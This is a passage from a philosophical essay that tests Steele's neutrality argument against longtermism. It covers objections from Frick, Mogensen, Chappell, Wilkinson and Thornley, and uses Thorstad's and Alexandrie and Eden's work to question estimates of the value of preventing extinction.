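The analogy with the pond is much stronger for Fixed Lives, where someone in the future is badly off and a sacrifice today would help. In Additional Lives, nobody needs rescuing, because the people who would benefit will never exist if the sacrifice isn't made. Many philosophers who would wade into the pond without hesitation reject the repugnant conclusion. Steele extends the analogy because neutrality, the obvious way of rejecting Additional Lives, implies the offset maxim instead. But that maxim implies only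 that a large enough future population can make a sacrifice not worse, which falls short of a duty to make it. Steele writes in her abstract that neutrality can have "demanding" implications for present people, and this is true mainly in the sense that they lose an objection to being made worse off.

Her practical advice holds up better. Suppose the donor's project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, rather than the one in a million estimated earlier. It then secures 0.01 extra lives in expectation, worth a tenth of a unit on the total view, so the sure gain of 1,000 units is better. The sure gain is also better under neutrality, because the project is worse at every value of c. Leaving aside the small benefit to people now alive, the two views start to favour the sure gain at the same probability, one in a hundred million. A critic can therefore defeat the case for the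 project on either view by showing that the true chance is below that figure. If the critic instead accepts the one-in-a-million estimate and converts the donor to neutrality, the project only moves from "better" to "not worse".

Population forecasts are open to the same kind of challenge. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), where contributors introduce their chapters in *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie reports that he and Maya Eden found no guarantee in standard population models that humanity's numbers would recover after a catastrophe. If they did not recover, a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would also prevent about 99 percent of future lives. Even on the total view, the gap between peace and that catastrophe would then be larger than the gap between the catastrophe and extinction.

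In her *Conversation* article, Steele warns of a "big jump" between what is possible and what is pertinent to our actual choices. Extreme scenarios help people see what they are committed to, but whether a particular scenario deserves further investigation is partly an empirical question. Humanity already faces threats it understands quite well, such as climate change and biodiversity loss, and she notes that it has little time to deal with them.

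## Testing the argument against objections

Disputing the facts is the best way to resist longtermism only if no moral objection defeats Steele's argument. The simplest objection is that neutrality does have the implications she derives from it, but they are not a problem.

### Whether greediness is a defect

Broome gave up neutrality because he accepts what Frick calls the decomposition principle, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many of Broome's respondents, including Rabinowicz, Frick and the philosopher Jacob Nebel, would rather give up this principle than neutrality.

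If "neutral" means "incommensurable", the principle fails even in ordinary cases. For Sartre's student, a night on a crowded train would make joining the Free French slightly worse, but still not worse than staying with his mother. Greediness is then just what normally happens when one of two incommensurable options gets slightly better or worse.

Large losses are harder to accept. If the journey would almost certainly kill the student, staying would be better, so incommensurability has limits in his case. But Steele's neutral range has no upper limit, and even a limited range lets added lives offset enormous losses if there are enough of them. A trillion lives at 5 can offset a loss of almost 5 trillion units. Thornley lists Rabinowicz among the philosophers who interpret the range as one of parity. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, it is permissible to prefer either outcome. That seems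 right when Eve loses one unit and Cain gains a good life, but it also implies that someone who prefers extinction to peace is making no mistake.

Steele's argument starts from the premise that a population and the same population with good lives added are incommensurable, so a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post is wrong to list her among authors who assume that all futures fit on a single metric. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions* reports the same premise in her 2025 chapter.

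### Reasons that depend on who exists

A critic can also accept that two outcomes are incommensurable and still think we should choose one of them. Steele credits Frick and Nebel with a "compelling story" about why people have reasons to make others happy but not to create happy people. Frick compares these reasons to promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Similarly, our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing. Nebel uses the related idea of conditional goods to explain how a miserable existence could be worse for someone than never existing, even though a happy existence is not better.

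Conditional reasons can let present people's gains decide a choice. Between peace and extinction, the two people alive today exist either way, and each would lose 9 units through extinction. The third person would have a good life under peace but has no complaint about extinction, since she would never exist. So there are strong reasons to choose peace and none to choose extinction. Conditional reasons also support the choices Setiya would want the donor to make. She should choose the sure gain of 1,000 units for present people if the project adds only future lives, but she should choose the project if it also brings present people 40,000 units in expectation.

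One cost is that what someone should choose can depend on which other options are available. Mogensen describes how this works in Frick's recent writing, using three outcomes:

- (5, –), in which one person lives alone
- (5, 1), in which a second person has a modestly good life
- (4, 4), in which both do fairly well

Frick holds that (5, –) is better than (4, 4) when these are the only options, so the second person's good life doesn't offset the first person's loss. He also holds that (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –) when only those two are available. But when all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, –), because choosing it would be unjust to the second person, who could have had 4.

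Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise naturally, without anyone choosing them. The ranking then has no options to depend on, so it is unclear how Frick can avoid the conclusion that (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –). This objection is stronger against claims about which outcomes are better than against claims about what to choose, since anyone who is choosing has a set of options. The critic can therefore keep the advice to put present people first, but not Setiya's simpler argument that extra lives drop out of the calculation of which outcome is better.

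Uncertainty makes conditional reasons harder to apply. Suppose one option creates Cain at welfare level 2 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other creates him at level 8 if it lands tails. Whichever way the coin lands, one option gives Cain a good life and the other leaves him uncreated, so he has no complaint about either. But both options give him the same chance of existing, and if he does exist, he will be much better off under the second.

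Choices about the far future resemble this example, because nobody knows which people will exist under any policy. A reform that improves future lives can improve the prospects of each possible person, even if it changes who is born. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Teruji Thomas examines how to combine the procreation asymmetry with uncertainty. Wilkinson cites him as showing that various theories of betterness that include the asymmetry lead to longtermism. So even if conditional reasons defeat the argument for adding future people, the argument for improving future lives may still hold.

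### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

Neutrality might seem to have a much worse implication than greediness, namely that extinction would be an improvement. Any long future will contain some miserable people, and if their lives make the world worse while happy lives make it no better, nothing would seem to offset the harm. Nils Holtug and others have argued that this asymmetry between miserable and happy lives does imply that extinction would be better.

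Mogensen replies that the argument relies on the decomposition principle, which supporters of the asymmetry have independent reason to reject. He gives a more direct argument using three outcomes:

- (5, –, –)
- (5, 1, 1)
- (5, −1, 5)

Moving from the second outcome to the third takes 2 units from one person and gives another 4, so the third is plausibly better. By neutrality, the first is not better than the second, so it is not better than the third either, even though the third adds a person with a bad life. The earlier formula generalizes this result. If the neutral range starts at zero and the added lives contain more happiness than misery in total, adding them raises the sum at c = 0 and so does not make the world worse.

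But good lives can also cancel the value of anything else that survival would preserve, as Mogensen points out. This is a problem for Setiya's proposal to care about whether the human story continues. Even if its continuation is valuable in itself, the people who continue it are extra lives, and under neutrality they could offset that value. Setiya would have to explain why greediness can cancel the value of present people's welfare but not the value of continuing the story.

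### Giving up neutrality

In his reply to Setiya, Chappell concludes that neutrality is false. He argues that it doesn't fully solve the repugnant conclusion, the problem that led Setiya to reject the total view. Under neutrality, a utopia is still not better than a vast population of barely good lives, because the two are incommensurable. For example, two hundred people at 1 have a higher sum than ten people at 10 when c = 0 (200 to 100), but a lower sum when c = 1 (0 to 90).

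Chappell also claims that, under neutrality, a good enough party for people alive today could outweigh the loss of all future generations. This doesn't follow from the greedy version. Suppose a party raises the welfare of two present people from 5 to 10 but prevents two future people from living at 9. The party's advantage is 10 − 18 + 2c, which is negative when c is below 4, so the missing lives can prevent the party from being an improvement. But the party isn't worse overall if the range extends above 4, and many people would share Chappell's view that ending humanity for a party is plainly wrong.

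His other argument compares lives with moments within a life. Someone neutral about additional happy years would have to say that an early death does no harm. A supporter of conditional reasons has a good answer: a person who dies young has already existed and loses those years, whereas someone who is never born loses nothing.

Rejecting neutrality does not help critics of longtermism, because the most obvious replacements restore the value of extra lives. The total view brings back Additional Lives in full. MacAskill's alternative, which sets a critical level slightly above zero, makes the repugnant conclusion less extreme but implies the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to create one person in misery than twenty people whose lives are modestly good. If the critical level is 2, for example, adding one person at −10 lowers the sum by 12, while adding twenty people at 1 lowers it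 by 20. Thornley argues that views with a single critical level cannot avoid certain versions of the sadistic conclusion or of the repugnant conclusion.

Chappell sees more promise in variable value views, on which an extra life can count for less as the population grows, and in perfectionism, which values excellence in lives, though he admits that they too have serious drawbacks. Both approaches also give us reasons to want more excellent lives, so they still support preventing extinction if the future is likely to contain them.

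### Looking for another moral theory

Someone might hope to find a theory that avoids longtermism without greediness or the repugnant conclusion. Wilkinson's main result without risk shows how difficult this is, even if the number of people stays fixed. He considers critics who deny that we can ever improve the world by making present people worse off so that different, happier people will live in the future. Both Setiya and Plant, he notes, appeal to the thought that such a change is worse for some people and better for nobody. Wilkinson proves that this denial is inconsistent with three conditions:

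- Same-Person Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes and each is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good. If someone is also better off in it, it is better.
- Transitivity: if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- Same-Number Comparability: if two outcomes contain the same number of people, at least one of them is at least as good as the other.

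The proof uses three outcomes. In this version, a great life is at 8 and a life that is merely okay is at 2:

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| J | 2 | – | – | 8 | 8 | – |
| K | – | 8 | – | 2 | – | 2 |

Ada is alive today. The move from H to J makes her worse off and replaces two future people with two happier ones, so the critics deny that J is better than H. Same-Person Pareto implies that it doesn't matter when people live, so the same reasoning applies to anyone who exists in both outcomes. The move from J to K makes Dan worse off, and the move from K to H makes Ben worse off. Both moves bring smaller gains elsewhere than the move from H to J does, so the critics must also deny that K is better than J and that H is better than K.

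Because the outcomes are comparable, H is at least as good as J, J is at least as good as K, and K is at least as good as H. By transitivity, all three are equally good. Raising Cleo in H from 2 to 8 gives a new outcome that is better than H, and therefore better than K. But the move from K to the new outcome takes Ben from 8 to 2 and replaces Dan and Fay, at 2, with Ada and Cleo, at 8. The critics said such a move could never be an improvement.

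Neutrality combined with the totalist rule satisfies all three conditions and ranks J above H, so it supports longtermism about the quality of future lives. The person-affecting rule avoids the contradiction by giving up Same-Number Comparability. But it makes neutrality greedier, so critics who use it to escape Wilkinson's result face a worse version of the problem Steele describes.

Wilkinson extends the result to small probabilities. We can start with a better future that is certain, make it slightly less likely but vastly better, and repeat this until its probability is only one in a thousand. Someone who denies that the final gamble beats a sure benefit to present people must reject transitivity or one of the steps. Rejecting a step means accepting what Wilkinson calls timidity, the view that no gain is large enough to justify a tiny increase in risk.

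Wilkinson's extension of the argument to extinction threatens neutrality less. It needs a further principle, which he calls Benign Excellent Addition. On this principle, if a change is an improvement, then making it and also adding someone with an excellent life gives an outcome at least as good as the original. Neutrality with an unlimited range violates this principle, because the added life can cancel the improvement. Wilkinson writes in a note that a weaker principle is enough, which requires only that the new outcome is not worse than the original. But unlimited neutrality with the totalist rule satisfies the weaker principle and the three conditions, and it never ranks a larger population above a smaller one. Supporters of neutrality can therefore consistently deny that preventing extinction is an improvement, if they can accept that peace is not better than extinction.

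Thornley tries to reduce greediness by attributing incommensurability to imprecise exchange rates between the good and bad things in lives, rather than to a neutral range. On views with a neutral range, even a life with nothing good or bad in it can cancel gains. Suppose everyone else gains 50 units in total, and we add a hundred people who never wake up and have welfare 0 throughout. The total effect becomes 50 − 100c, which is no longer an improvement. On Thornley's view, suppose a life contains 5 units of joy and 3 of suffering, and it takes between 1 and 2 units of joy to make up for each unit of suffering. The life's value then lies between 2 and −1, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. An empty life has a value of exactly 0, so it cannot cancel any gains.

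This removes some of the strangest offsets, and Thornley says it also avoids the sadistic conclusion. But a life with plenty of joy and little suffering has positive value at every exchange rate, so adding it improves the world. A critic who adopts this view to avoid greediness therefore has to accept part of the longtermist argument for preventing extinction, at least if such lives are likely to be common.

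### The arithmetic of extinction risk

Some critics respond to these puzzles by giving up on rational choice and optimisation. Steele asks what we would use instead, and recommends checking how the best choice changes under different moral and empirical assumptions. Thorstad (2023), one of the volume's editors, has done this for the empirical assumptions. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that even on a broadly totalist view of population, longtermists greatly overestimate the value of reducing the risk of extinction.

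He starts with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes that Earth could hold 10^16 future lives over the next billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million then seems to save 100 million lives. But humanity must survive ten million centuries for all those people to live. For the chance of surviving that long to be even one in 100 million, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. So a seemingly tiny reduction in risk over the whole future requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people today have little control over most of those centuries.

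The same correction changes the calculation in Setiya's essay, which gave 8 million lives saved in expectation. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every later century, its expected future is about four more centuries. At Setiya's 800 million people per century, that gives 3.2 billion future people instead of 8 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction then saves 3,200 lives in expectation. With a risk of 1 percent per century, the figure is about 79,000, and with 0.1 percent it is about 800,000. All three figures are below the million people the donor could save today.

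People who are most pessimistic about future risks may have the weakest case for working to reduce one of them. Thorstad finds this pattern in a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity. In one of its models, a programme costs between $31 and $1,600 for each year of life saved. If the programme reduces risk only in this century, and the overall risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

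Longtermists can reply that the risk of extinction may be high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, so surviving this century would secure a very long future. Thorstad mostly sets this hypothesis aside. His argument therefore shows how much the case for preventing extinction depends on a forecast about later centuries, but not that preventing extinction has little value.

Thorstad also questions the assumption that the population will stay large. Demographers expect it to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. A return to high fertility would change this, but he notes that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest.

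Thorstad suggests that neutrality might "carry the day" against even astronomical numbers of future lives. If Steele is right, neutrality can at most make the extinction project no longer better than saving a million people today. But if the project saves only 3,200 lives in expectation, saving the million is better both under neutrality and on the total view.

### Whether humanity would bounce back

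In his comparison of peace, catastrophe and extinction, Setiya describes longtermists as treating the death of 99 percent of humanity as a temporary loss from which we "will (or at least may) bounce back". Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test this assumption against three standard models of fertility:

- In a model where social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population never makes up the loss.
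- In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and more children, and the population recovers.
- In a model named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents are richer but give up more income when they spend time with children, so the population may recover partly or fall further.

The Malthusian model is the only one that clearly predicts a recovery, but economists generally consider it irrelevant to modern fertility, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. It could become relevant again if groups with high fertility came to dominate the population, or if limits on energy or land constrained AI-driven growth.

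Alexandrie and Eden have another argument that depends less on which theory of family size is right. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of the world's factories, housing and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages and the economic reasons for having children stay the same. If natural resources do not limit growth, the population then remains half of what it would have been. Preventing such a war would save half as many lives as preventing extinction, both now and in the long run.

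If the population does not recover after the catastrophe, and the neutral range has no upper limit, neutrality also implies that world peace is not better than the death of 99 percent of humanity, an implication Setiya would not welcome. The earlier model of his comparison gave both outcomes the same future population, which made peace better. Suppose instead that peace leads to a hundred future people at 9 and the catastrophe to only one, while the two people alive today are at 10 under peace and at 1 after the catastrophe. The advantage of peace is then 18 + 99(9 − c), which is negative when c is above about 9.2. A neutral range with no upper limit includes such values of c, so peace is not better.
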